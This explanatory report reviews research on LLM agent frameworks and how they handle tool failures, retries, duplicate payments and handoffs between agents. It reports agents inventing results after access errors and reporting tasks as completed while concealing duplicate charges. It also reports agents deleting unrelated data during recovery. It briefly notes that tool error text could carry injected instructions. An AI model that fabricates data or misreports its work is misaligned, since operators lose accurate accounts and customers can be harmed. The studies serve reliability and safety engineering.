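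These were all single agents. In a team, a false balance could pass from the agent that looked it up to another that approves a loan. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced errors through failed runs of multi-agent systems, including CaptainAgent and Magentic-One, which both use AutoGen. In 25 runs that went wrong because of a fabrication, the failure became visible a median of five steps later. Fabrication was the original error in 39% of the CaptainAgent runs but only 7% of the Magentic-One runs. These figures show that false values can spread through a team, but not how often broken tools cause this, because not all of the fabrications followed a tool failure.

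### The same error in a different place

A framework also determines where an error appears in the conversation. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models with the same error text, varying its position and the messages around it.

When a temporary error stayed in the tool's message, five of six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, although repeating it was the correct response. When the software removed the failed call from the history and put a note about it, with advice to retry, in the user's message, all six repeated the call every time. But when no retry could fix the error, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in only 2% of cases with this rewritten history, compared with 95% when the error stayed in the tool's message. It stopped in 100% of cases when the software kept the failed call and added the note in a new user message.

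Woo and colleagues then tested the new-message format on Qwen Code, a coding agent, with a data service that always refused access. With the added note, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, a keyword check found such a report in seven of 12 runs, and the agent wrote a file of made-up results in five. The agent had received an access error in every run, so marking the failure was not enough. The test used only two models and six tasks, and the results could differ with other agents.

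On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, the format raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones, but it made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks. One difficulty is that the software has to recognise each error from its wording, which varies by framework. LangChain's tool errors begin with "Error:", for example, while the OpenAI Agents SDK uses a full sentence. On ToolMaze, the software gave the right advice for only 29.8% of explicit errors and no advice for most of the rest.

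Several frameworks already offer ways to handle tool errors. In October 2026, Woo and colleagues surveyed their documentation:

- Google's Agent Development Kit has a plug-in that retries a failed tool up to three times and asks the model to reflect on the error.
- LangChain has middleware for tool errors and for retries.
- The OpenAI Agents SDK turns an exception into a message, using a function the developer can replace.
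- Claude Code lets developers add context after a failed call.

They found no controlled evaluation of any of these handlers, so developers choosing between them have no published evidence about which leads to more honest reports.

### Asking for a status line

Sethi and colleagues tested several additions to the deployment prompt. The most effective one required the agent to begin its answer with the line `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`.

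| Change to the deployment prompt | Dishonest rate |
|---|---|
| None | 14.10% |
| Add an instruction to check the result | 6.54% |
| Replace the instruction to rely on the tool with one to check its result | 4.51% |
| Add the required status line | 0.87% |

Their explanation is that the status line gives the model an alternative to answering, which an instruction to check the result does not. This is plausible, but the added text also lists what counts as a failure, including nulls, redacted placeholders and unreadable text. That list closely matches the benchmark's failure types, so the status line might work less well on unfamiliar failures.

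Adding the same text to the frameworks' prompts also helped, though more dishonest responses remained. On the half of the domains kept aside for testing, the rate of dishonest responses fell from 28.29% to 6.09% for CrewAI, from 13.41% to 3.56% for LlamaIndex, and from 12.06% to 5.81% for smolagents.

A program can also read the status line easily. More than 99% of responses marked FAILED were honest reports, while nearly half of the responses without a status line contained fabrications. A scaffold could therefore hold back any answer that lacks one.

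The benchmark cannot measure the line's downsides when tools work. Every tool result in it was unusable, so an agent that always wrote FAILED would get a perfect score. Framework developers would need to test the line on successful calls before making it a default.

### Warnings, permission and enforcement

A status line also depends on whether the model can detect a problem. The model could not do so in the main experiment by Dip and colleagues, where agents had to count how many of 400 records met two or three conditions. The server returned a plausible wrong number, for example by ignoring the last condition.

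The scaffold can detect this by asking the same API more questions. Let *N*(*A*) be the number of records that meet condition *A*. On a working API:

*N*(*A* and *B*) + *N*(*A* and not *B*) = *N*(*A*)

Suppose a bank has 300 savings accounts, 40 of them frozen. Separate queries for frozen and unfrozen savings accounts should return counts of 40 and 260, which add up to 300. If the API ignores the frozen-status condition, both queries return 300, and the sum is 600. The sum doesn't match the total, so the check fails, even though each response looks normal.

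Dip and colleagues compared several ways to use this check. The table gives the share of runs with a wrong answer, averaged over seven open models and then for three versions of GPT-5.6:

| Response to a failed check | Open models | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| Warn the model | 70.1% | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Warn it and permit "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
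| Withhold the number | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

For the open models, a warning alone made almost no difference. Allowing them to answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%, but individual models' rates ranged from 0% to 59%. When the models were allowed to give that answer but there was no check, 73.3% of answers were wrong, because the models had no evidence that the number was false. When the scaffold withheld the number and accepted only counts that had passed the check, no model answered wrongly more than 4% of the time.

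Withholding prevents false answers but rarely leads to correct ones. During faults, the open models' rate of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, and in nearly all other cases they reported that the count could not be determined. Accuracy on tasks without a fault stayed at 84.9%. The check also misses faults that keep the sums consistent. On six new kinds of fault, it reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

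Leaving the check to the model had a much larger downside. When the three GPT-5.6 models had to run it themselves, they gave few wrong answers during faults, but their accuracy on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%. An instruction meant to prevent fabrication can therefore make agents reject good data. The status line may carry the same risk, but this has not been tested.

Other prompt instructions helped only when the problem was visible to the agent. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never invent values. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% when permission was denied, but did not improve when data was partial (38% before, 40% after). In Kraishan's experiment, telling agents to check each result did not increase detection. Kaynar and colleagues also had a second, stronger model monitor the agent and used program checks on its final answer, which together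 lowered overall fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. This combination was least useful for partial data, because a sum of incomplete rows is consistent with everything the tool returned.

### Changes that frameworks could ship as defaults

LangGraph already has a setting that returns tool exceptions to the model as marked errors, so making this the default would be a small change. Agents could then recover or explain the failure. But they could also give a false answer, which is impossible if the exception ends the run, so the change might lower the failure rate while raising the harm rate. A developer whose agent makes loan decisions may prefer to let the exception end the run.

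CrewAI could add the status line to the prompt template it already inserts. It could also store the status separately from the answer, so that the next agent or a scorer receives it. LangGraph leaves more of the prompt to the developer, so it would probably have to offer the line as middleware.

Sethi and colleagues suggest converting unsignalled failures into signalled ones before they reach the model. They did not test this, but the experiment that replaced partial data with an explicit message gives it some support. A framework could safely flag a missing field if the developer had declared it required. It could not treat every empty result as an error, because a customer may have no transactions.

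Frameworks could also reject any request that contains a parameter the API does not document. Dip and colleagues gave agents slightly wrong documentation for nine real APIs, and this check alone cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.0%. The check requires the API's list of parameters, and it cannot catch a badly formatted value in a valid parameter, so every answer was still wrong on one API that ignored badly formatted dates.

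The counting check is less suitable as a general default because it requires two extra queries for each condition and an API that supports "not". It also doesn't help with a single account balance. A framework could offer it as an option for database tools.

Woo and colleagues would give automatic retry advice only for tools that are safe to call twice, since a payment may have gone through even if the call timed out. Their format also copies the tool's error text into a user message, where the model may give it more authority. An attacker who controlled the tool could put instructions in that text, but Woo and colleagues did not test this risk.

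## When do automatic retries repeat an action that already happened?

Automatic retries repeat an action when the first request took effect, or is about to, but no confirmation reached the software that sent it. An agent that checks whether the action happened before retrying avoids most of these duplicates if the first action is already visible. If the first request is still on its way, the check finds nothing and the retry creates a duplicate. Services can prevent such duplicates by accepting an idempotency key, and agents usually send one when they can.

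### A payment that times out

Suppose an agent tells a payment service to charge a customer $40, and no reply arrives within 30 seconds. The request may have been lost, or the service may have charged the card and the reply was lost. The agent's software receives the same timeout in both cases, so the timeout doesn't show whether a retry would collect the payment or charge the customer twice. Giving up avoids a double charge but leaves the order unpaid if the request was lost.

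The request may also be waiting in a queue, in which case the service might charge the card a minute later. An agent that checks the customer's payments before then finds none.

Repeated calls are a problem only for writes, which are calls that change something outside the program. The Amazon Builders' Library article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* treats writes as unsafe to retry unless the service ensures that repeats have no further effect.

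### How three layers of retries can send 27 requests

A tool call usually passes through several pieces of software, and more than one of them may retry. Suppose the model calls a failed tool up to three times, the framework runs the tool up to three times per call, and the payment library sends each request up to three times. If no confirmation arrives, the service receives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests. If it carries out all of them, the customer pays $1,080 instead of $40.

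Let *p* be the chance that an attempt ends without a confirmation, and assume that attempts are independent. The retries stop at the first confirmation, so:

expected requests = 1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*²⁶ = (1 − *p*²⁷) / (1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.5, the average number of attempts is about 2, slightly more than the 1.75 from a single layer of three attempts. With *p* = 0.9, it is about 9.4, compared with 2.7 for the single layer. Stacked retries therefore seem harmless in ordinary testing but add many more attempts during an outage.

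In *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, Mehan and Saluja (2026) derived an upper bound for systems in which every layer can fail, not only the last. In this example, the bound is (1 + *p* + *p*²)³, or about 5.4 when *p* is 0.5. They also found retry code in 23 of 200 open-source Python projects, and none of the 23 coordinated retries across services. In their simulation of a five-service system with widespread failures, adding retries lowered the share of successful requests from 55.4% to 41.5% because the retries took up capacity that new requests needed.

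Agent scaffolds stack retries too. Crewroom, the desktop scaffold that Joshi (2026) describes in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, sends a failing model request up to 18 times, with three attempts in each of up to six rounds. Repeating a model request takes time and money, but it doesn't repeat an action such as charging a customer's card. The scaffold in *LongSearchEval* (2026), an evaluation of web-search agents, retries model requests automatically but returns a failed web request to the model as an error. It can also restart a failed process and resume from a checkpoint, which could repeat an action in a system with write tools.

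Amazon usually retries at only one point in the stack. That would limit the example to three requests, which could still result in three payments.

### LIMBO: what agents do after an uncertain write

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measures how often agents duplicate writes in LIMBO, a simulated workplace Li built with six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. In one task, the agent charges two or three customers for an invoice and then notifies the finance team. LIMBO introduces one of twelve faults at a chosen write. A program then compares the task's requirements with a ledger of everything the services did. A double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

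The study covers 25,930 episodes with nine models. Li grouped six of them as frontier models and two as weaker ones, and left GPT-4.1 out of the combined figures because it had completed only 87% of its planned runs. The table shows how often agents duplicated a write in Li's basic scaffold, a simple loop of model and tool calls:

| What happened to the request | What the agent received | Frontier models | Weaker models |
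|---|---|---|---|
| Executed, but the reply got lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| Executed, but the service returned an error | Server error | 8% | 47% |
| Executed 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% | 70–71% |
| Arrived twice and executed twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

In the first two rows, a check can reveal that the action has already happened. Frontier models nearly always checked after a timeout, but a server error misled them more often. The 0.5% figure therefore applies only to lost replies, not to every fault that a check could resolve.

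These rates also depend on the instructions. Every task ended with a request to perform each action exactly once, which many real users would not think to include. When Li removed that request, the duplicate rate on faults that a check could resolve rose from 4% to 7% for the frontier models tested and from 29% to 51% for the weaker ones.

In the third row, checking the service's records before resending did not prevent duplicates. The agents found no sign of the action and sent the request again, and then the original went through. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending still caused a duplicate. Most had waited as long as the documentation said new records take to appear, but they counted from the timeout, when the action had not yet happened.

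Some agents asked a simulated human operator instead. GPT-6 Astra did this in one run after a post to LinkedIn timed out, and the post appeared only once. The model had the lowest duplicate rate on delayed requests, 25% (95% confidence interval 13% to 42%). Agents can do worse with a check that misses pending requests than with no check at all. When a service offered no way to check, they asked the operator in 87% of cases and duplicated 13% of the writes, compared with 28–31% when they could check.

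In the fourth row, the network delivers one request twice, the service acts on both copies, and the agent receives an ordinary success message, so the agent has no decision to make. Five of the six frontier models had a duplicate rate of 74% and the sixth had 75%, so the rate depended almost entirely on the services.

### Why checking first cannot guarantee a single payment

Li proved that no rule based on checking alone can always complete a payment exactly once if requests can be delayed without limit. The proof compares two situations that look the same to the agent:

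1. A payment request without an idempotency key times out. In situation A, the service never carries it out. In situation B, the service carries it out after a delay *δ*.
2. Suppose the agent's rule always gets the customer's payment made in situation A within a time *T* of the timeout. The original request will never work, so the agent must send another one within that time.
3. Let *λ* be the time a completed payment takes to appear in the service's records, and suppose that *δ* is longer than *T* + *λ*. Until the agent resends, every check finds no payment in either situation.
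4. The agent has the same information in both situations, so it resends in B as well.
5. The service then carries out the original request too, and the customer pays twice.

However long the agent waits, the delay could be longer. A more capable model can't avoid this, because the proof doesn't depend on how the agent reasons. An agent that never resends avoids the duplicate, but then nobody gets paid in situation A.

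Waiting works if the service guarantees that no request takes effect more than *Δ* after the timeout. The agent can wait *Δ* + *λ*, check once, and resend only if the payment is missing. Li notes that few services publish such a limit.

### Why idempotency keys work

Suppose the agent attaches the idempotency key "order-7731" to the payment request. If the service receives the same request with that key again, it returns the first result without charging the card a second time.

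The agent can then resend the request with the same key until it gets a confirmation. The confirmation shows that the payment happened, and the service's rule ensures that it happened only once. The rule also prevents a duplicate payment if the original request arrives late or the network delivers a second copy, because both carry the key. This assumes that the service eventually replies and still has the key stored when the repeat arrives.

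In LIMBO's standard version, only two of the eleven kinds of write that are unsafe to repeat accepted a key. Li changed the other nine to accept one and reran the tasks with four of the models. The agents attached keys in 98% of the episodes with a fault, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The rate fell from 61% to 9% for delayed requests and from 74% to 7% for requests delivered twice.

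Li also tested a scaffold that made agents wait before checking. Exactly-once success in the table means that the agent completed the task and performed no action too many times:

| Method | Success, 90-second delay | Success, delays from 40 seconds to 2 hours | Average time with the longer delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added wait | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
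| Wait 1 hour, then check | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every write | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

When the delay was short and fixed, waiting did slightly better than keys because agents sometimes used keys wrongly. None of the 432 resent requests that kept their original key caused a duplicate, but 68% of the 56 first sent without a key did, as did both requests for which the agent made up a new key.

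The same mistake can occur in a scaffold. LangGraph reruns a failed node from its beginning, so code that generates a random key inside the node would create a new one each time. The developer would have to create the key in an earlier node and store it in the graph's state, or use a fixed value such as the order number.

### When the scaffold matters

In LIMBO, Li found that duplicate rates differed little between scaffolds. The rate was 26% in the basic scaffold, 27% in GitHub Copilot CLI, 29% in Hermes and 30% in Codex CLI. But when Li added automatic retries below the model, exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%, which suggests that the scaffold can still matter a great deal.

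Those retries worked like a common client default. After a timeout or a server error, the software resent the request up to three times without telling the model. When a reply was lost, the software therefore repeated the action before the model could check whether it had already happened. GPT-6 Sol's duplicate rate rose from 20% to 49%, close to the 52% of the weakest model in the test, so the stronger model's caution no longer helped.

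Both results can hold because the three production scaffolds probably differed little in this setting. With GPT-5.6 Sol, all three had duplicate rates of 0–2% on faults that a check could resolve. If one had silently repeated writes after a timeout, its rate should have been much higher. Li also gave them the same instructions and limited them to LIMBO's tools, which removed some of their normal differences. The comparison shows that these three products handle failed writes alike, so only the added retries show the effect of handling them differently.

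Ordinary benchmark scores for completion and efficiency would favour automatic retries, even though this setting raised the duplicate rate to 50%. Agents with automatic retries completed nearly all tasks when duplicates weren't penalised, and they used fewer tool calls per episode (6.6 instead of 8.7) and about 30% fewer tokens.

Li did not test AutoGen, CrewAI or LangGraph. CrewAI's two default retries could cause the same problem if they repeat a write, but its documentation doesn't specify whether they do. A LangGraph developer could also cause it by attaching a retry policy to a node that makes payments.

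*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) used LangGraph, but not its default behaviour. The baseline prompt told a Gemini Flash-Lite agent to retry failed calls without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. The study compared this with a wrapper, code around each tool that checked whether the action had happened before retrying and supplied a key. In 300 simulated runs across two tasks, the wrapper reduced duplicates at the highest fault level from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other. Checking seems to have produced most of the benefit, since in a separate test a version that checked but never retried had about 20% duplicates, compared with 28% for the full wrapper and 42% for the baseline.

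A similar wrapper made almost no difference to the frontier models in LIMBO, because they already checked. Another of Li's wrappers raised GPT-6 Sol's duplicates in delayed cases from 50% to 71%. The model was told that the wrapper would check before any repeat, and it then asked the operator in only 3% of those cases instead of 12%. Duplicates rose because the wrapper's check couldn't detect pending requests either. Framework developers who add such a safeguard should not overstate to the model what the safeguard can do.

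All of these tests used single agents, so they don't show how often one agent in a team repeats another's action.

### Harms that a duplicate count misses

An agent can avoid duplicates by leaving the work undone. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, gave models a single decision after a timeout, in software tasks such as publishing a release. The prompt explained that the original key made a retry safe. In some versions it also displayed a second key, which gave no protection, under different descriptions. GPT-5.6 Luna made 40 decisions with each version:

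| Description of the second key | Safe retry | Unsafe retry | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second key | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |

The second and third versions both caused no duplicates, but in the third the agent left 18 cases unresolved, so the release would never appear if the original request had failed. An unsafe retry can also look like a success if the original request failed, so Liu and colleagues score whether a retry was justified separately from its outcome. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra retried safely every time, so the effect may be specific to Luna and these four tasks, but it shows that a few words in a tool's output can change whether an agent recovers.

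Software can also prevent a duplicate without being able to determine whether the action happened. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, interrupted a purpose-built agent runtime at chosen points and removed its safeguards in turn. The full runtime repeated no actions in 200 trials, while simpler versions repeated 117. Without the step that queries the service after a crash, the runtime still repeated no actions, but it could not determine the outcome in any of 100 crashes that followed a completed action. In the payment example, the customer would pay once and might never receive the order.

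When Xu removed the runtime's ledger of planned and completed actions, none of the 170 completed actions in one comparison had a record of completion. With the full set of safeguards, the runtime handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version, and it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved when it could not save its evidence. Xu replayed stored model responses from only 24 cases, so the hundreds of trials are not independent, and they don't measure how live agents would respond.

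Agents can do other damage when they recover from their own mistakes. In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, agents write blocks of code that make several calls. A block may add a product to a shopping cart and then fail on the next line, with the product already in the cart. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied what agents did next in recorded runs, without introducing any faults. Of 143 confirmed cases with a clear outcome, 30 led to a harmful recovery:

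- In 20 cases, the agent repeated an action.
- In four, it deleted something unrelated to the task, such as the contents of a cart that existed before the run.
- In six, it made a new but wrong change, such as ordering the wrong product.

Trofimov and Novikov estimated a harmful recovery rate of 24.6% (95% interval 15.6–34.4%) after adjusting for how they sampled the runs. Nearly all the confirmed cases came from one shopping app, and more than half came from a single set-up with the model gpt-oss-20b, so current models may behave differently. A wrong order may also be a planning mistake that would have happened without the failure.

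A monitor for repeated calls detected 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all the harm. Idempotency keys that the scaffold built from the content of each call would have matched every harmful write in only 14 to 18 of the 30 cases. In 30 episodes, they would also have matched writes that the task required, for example when an agent emptied the cart and needed to add the same product again.

Letting the model choose the keys did not clearly help either. In a 17-episode pilot, gpt-oss-20b tended to give a repeated operation a new identifier, which made the repeat look like a new action. LIMBO's agents rarely did this, but they called tools directly instead of rewriting failed code, and most were stronger models.

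A late request can also undo newer work. Li showed this with real tools in *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (2026). Suppose an agent sets a price to $10, the request stalls, and a retry succeeds. The agent then changes the price to $20. If the stalled request now goes through, the price returns to $10. There is still only one price, so counting duplicates would not reveal the error.

One of the tools Li tested writes files and is labeled safe to call repeatedly. When Li delayed the first attempt, it emptied the file after the retry had reported success, then later wrote the text back. Another program reading the file in between would have found it blank. Li introduced these delays deliberately, so the tests show that the harm is possible but don't measure how common it is. A framework that retried every tool with this label could still lose data.

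### Duplicates reported as success

The agent's final report seldom mentions a duplicate. In the main LIMBO experiment, 1,279 episodes had at least one duplicate, and in 90% of them the agent reported the task as completed. In 80% of the 1,279, it also listed no action as uncertain, although the reporting tool had a field for this.

Some of these agents could not have known that the action had been repeated. When the network delivers a request twice, the agent receives only a success message, and a delayed payment may go through after the agent has finished. But others had received a timeout or a server error, resent the request, and not reported that the first request might have succeeded. An operator would have to check the payment service's records to find the second $40 charge.

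## What is lost when work passes from one agent to another?

A handoff usually preserves the first agent's conclusion but can lose what the next agent would need to check it, such as tool results, error messages and a record of unfinished work. The loss depends on whether the framework passes on the whole conversation, a task description with a summary, or only a final answer. In tests on AutoGen workflows, damaged handoffs often made the team of agents fail, sometimes without any error. None of the experiments described here traced a false value from a broken tool to a harmful action by another agent.

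### What the next agent receives

Suppose the sorter in the mailbox example has found 1,140 old newsletters, but one of its searches timed out. If the cleaner receives the whole conversation, and it still fits in the context window, the cleaner gets the user's approval rule and perhaps the record of the failed search. If the cleaner receives a task description and a summary, the summary may omit the rule, as many did in the compaction experiments. If it receives only the final answer, it gets a list of 1,140 messages, without the rule or any sign that a search timed out.

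The three frameworks have different defaults:

| Arrangement | What the receiving agent gets |
|---|---|
| AutoGen team, 0.4 and later | Every message the other agents have published |
| CrewAI tasks in sequence | Its own task description and the final outputs of earlier tasks |
| CrewAI delegation | A task and background that the delegating agent writes; only the answer goes back |
| LangGraph subgraph used as a node | The items of state that both graphs define, which may include all messages |
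| LangGraph subgraph called from a node's code | Whatever the developer's code passes in |

The AutoGen entry is based on Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.teams._group_chat._base_group_chat*. The CrewAI and LangGraph entries describe long-standing designs and have not been checked against the December 2026 releases. A developer can confirm what a framework passes on by printing the first prompt the receiving agent gets.

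Each agent in an AutoGen team shares its response with the others, but not the record of its tool calls. However, AutoGen's standard assistant has long returned the plain text of a tool result as its response, unless the developer has the model write a reply from it first. The next agent may therefore have to interpret an error or an empty result.

Programming mistakes can also break a handoff. Chen and colleagues, who built Apsis, classified 783 of their 861 reports as faults in a workflow's own logic. In one program built on Microsoft's Agent Framework, a step that checked for jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules) sent its decision in a format that no later step accepted. In another, the main workflow never connected its request to the smaller workflow meant to handle it.

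### Workers that pass on nothing

Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, measured how information disappeared inside a scaffold of their own. Its agent looks for the cause of computer faults in records of a Linux system's activity. It divides the investigation among several workers, and a final phase uses their findings to write the verdict. The researchers describe the route as five boundaries, each of which can lose information or waste work:

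| Boundary | Problem | Count from ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Tool to worker | The software cuts long results | 3,827 of 11,189 results cut |
| Receiving to acting | The step limit stops the worker | 51% of 554 workers stopped at exactly the limit |
| Acting to remembering | Resending old messages costs more | Input rose from 303,000 to 545,000 tokens when the software kept more history |
| Worker to final phase | The worker reports nothing | 98 of 554 workers |
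| One run to the next | Nothing carries over, by design | Not measured |

Findings were passed on only if a worker chose to report them, and about 18% of workers reported nothing. The final phase treated a missing report as "nothing found". In the mailbox example, a worker might search a folder for emails about a lawsuit and reach its step limit before reporting any. The agent that deletes messages would then treat the folder as safe to clear.

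These field counts don't show how many of the 98 silent workers had found something, how many had reached their step limit, or whether their silence changed a verdict. In a separate controlled experiment, Sehgal and colleagues repaired the scaffold and then put its defects back one at a time, but they report results only for the defect that cut tool output, so the effect of silent workers on the verdict remains unmeasured.

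The cut kept the beginning of each long result and deleted the rest. The table covers faults whose cause started during the recording, with 15 runs per version:

| Version | Correct diagnoses | Median tool calls | Findings per computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 14 of 15 | 53 | 0.61 |
| With the cut | 15 of 15 | 68 | 0.34 |
| With the cut and the data in reverse order | 15 of 15 | 76 | 0.31 |

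The agent did more work but was no less accurate. Reversing the data removed the culprit from every process list, but the agent still found it because it was the busiest process and appeared at the top of other tables. A less active culprit would be harder to find through those tables. In a test on one large recording with a culprit of this kind, the repaired version was right in three of six runs, and the version with the cut was right in none of five. Sehgal and colleagues consider it an open question whether the cut caused the accuracy gap they had seen in ordinary use.

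They also checked the code of seven packages for similar cuts. LangChain's core package had one that kept only the first 500 characters of a tool's output, and smolagents deleted the middle of results longer than 20,000 characters. They checked CrewAI 0.11.2, which is much older than 1.15.29, so the survey does not cover CrewAI's new previews.

### Damaged messages in AutoGen workflows

For *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged messages between agents. They built three workflows in AutoGen and ran them on 100 tasks, including online shopping, software repair and office work. In the sequential workflow, a planner instructs a worker, a verifier checks the worker's evidence, and another agent makes the decision. The flat workflow adds a direct route from the worker to the deciding agent. In the hierarchical workflow, a supervisor delegates the task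 to a worker and judges the evidence itself.

The software intercepted a message after one agent had written it and before the next agent received it. Some failed runs gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong, and how often this happened depended on the type of damage:

| Damage | Failures with no immediate signal |
|---|---|
| Evidence arrived with parts missing | 76.2% |
| Evidence arrived with altered content | 26.3% |
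| An old message replaced the new one | 10.0% |
| The request to the worker got lost | 2.3% |
| The evidence got lost or missed its deadline | 0% |

A missing message tends to stop the workflow, but an incomplete message can pass for a normal one. In one run, the verifier accepted evidence that had lost three required fields. The difference between missing and incomplete messages resembles the one between signalled and unsignalled tool failures, except that the fault is in a message between agents.

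The flat workflow completed 53.0% of its tasks despite the faults, compared with 3.3% for the sequential workflow and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. Among 1,408 cases run in every combination of workflow and model, switching to the flat workflow fixed 19.3% to 27.0% of failures, compared with 0.2% to 4.5% for switching the model.

Much of the flat workflow's advantage comes from the test's design, because the workflow's direct route carried a copy of the worker's evidence from before the software damaged it. A default AutoGen team also sends each message to several agents, but if the worker publishes an incomplete message, they all receive it incomplete. Zhou and colleagues found that evidence could not be recovered when the fault reached every route.

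Some runs recovered because the worker looked at the source again. In website administration tasks with one model, 110 sequential and hierarchical runs lost a message containing the worker's observations. In 82 of them, the worker later obtained another table, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. None of the matched runs used another tool after the worker had handed over its evidence, so evidence lost at that point was not recovered.

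The failure rates need careful interpretation because some tasks counted as successful only if the required evidence had arrived. The run with three missing fields failed under this rule even though its answer was correct. The study measured task failure and does not give a rate of harm.

### AgentChaos

AgentChaos, a tool by Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), damages a model's response before it reaches the agent, without changing the agent's code. The tool can replace a response with a server error or a timeout, empty it, cut it off at 30% of its length, garble its characters, or put it in the wrong format. It can do this to the response's text or to its tool request, either once, on every call, on 30% of calls, or on the first three calls.

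That makes 6 × 2 × 4 = 48 set-ups. Eight combined faults and nine that test particular positions in a run bring the total to 65. The researchers compared the share of tasks that each system solved at the first attempt with and without faults. The table gives the average drop, in percentage points, on HumanEval, a set of programming problems:

| System | How its agents work | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
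|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder | Planner, coder and debugger in a fixed order | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| MAD | Debate | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| AutoGen | Coder and program runner in conversation | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| EvoMAC | Several agents revise the work repeatedly | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

In the figures on the project's website, only MapCoder's last place is the same with all four models, although the site claims that the whole order is. EvoMAC lost the least of any system with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the second most with the other three models. The results support the narrower conclusion that MapCoder's fixed sequence was much more fragile than the other systems. According to the software's documentation, one early fault could reduce success in such a sequence by up to 83.87 points.

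AutoGen's coder gets the results of running its program, which may help it recover from a damaged response. That can't be the whole explanation, because AutoGen lost even less (7.1 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5) on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. The systems also differ in their prompts and retries, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how the agents are arranged.

AgentChaos found that shortened model responses did more damage than the other faults, and that the diagnostic methods it tested identified them correctly only 4.3% of the time. The next agent can mistake a shortened plan for a complete one. But the faults affect what the models return, not what tools return or what the framework passes on, so the results don't measure handoff defaults.

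### Errors in ordinary multi-agent runs

Experiments with deliberate faults do not measure how often teams of agents fail on their own. The best-known attempt to classify ordinary failures is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. They studied 150 traces (records of complete runs) and refined their categories until human annotators agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A language model then applied the 14 categories to more than 1,600 traces from seven systems, including AG2 and Magentic-One but not CrewAI or LangGraph.

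| Failure | Share of labelled failures |
|---|---|
| An agent repeats steps it has already completed | 15.7% |
| Agents don't recognise that the run should end | 12.4% |
| An agent loses part of the conversation history | 2.8% |

The 14 shares add up to 100%, so each is a percentage of the labelled failures, not of the runs. The low figure for lost history may be an undercount. Sehgal and colleagues point out that a run's log records what the software delivered to the model. If the software dropped something earlier, a reader of the log can't see the loss.

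Later work has found limits to these labels. Repetition, for example, is a poor sign of failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's categories to its own agents' runs and found repeated steps at high rates in both successful and failed runs (59% and 71%, respectively, with Gemini 3 Flash). In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators choosing among four categories derived from MAST reached a kappa of only 0.62. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that repeated steps, lost history and conversation resets depend on a shared process, so they don't arise in the same form when each agent keeps its own context.

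In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) looked for local errors that did not decide a run's outcome by themselves. They had a language model label the errors in 1,828 traces, 1,048 of them from MAST. The model labeled at least one error in 54.3% of successful runs and 75.2% of failed runs. Failed tool use was the most common type, at 24.5%.

The agent that made the error corrected it in 20.3% of the 3,044 cases and worked around it in 14.3%. A managing agent redirected the work in 9.8%, and another colleague repaired the error in 1.4%. In 17.6%, the error remained and later steps built on it. The other 36.6% were mostly trivial. Managers and colleagues together dealt with 340 errors, fewer than the 536 that went forward unrepaired, so a second agent is a weak safeguard unless its job is to check for errors.

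To test whether the errors mattered, Huang and colleagues restarted failed runs just before an error, with and without a correction. In a MetaGPT team, the share of these runs that succeeded was 46.2 percentage points higher with the correction than with a restart alone. For Magentic-One, the difference was 4.9 points, and the 95% confidence interval included zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the corrections, while some of the teams ran on the weaker Qwen3.6-27B, so part of the gain may come from using a stronger model to write the corrections.

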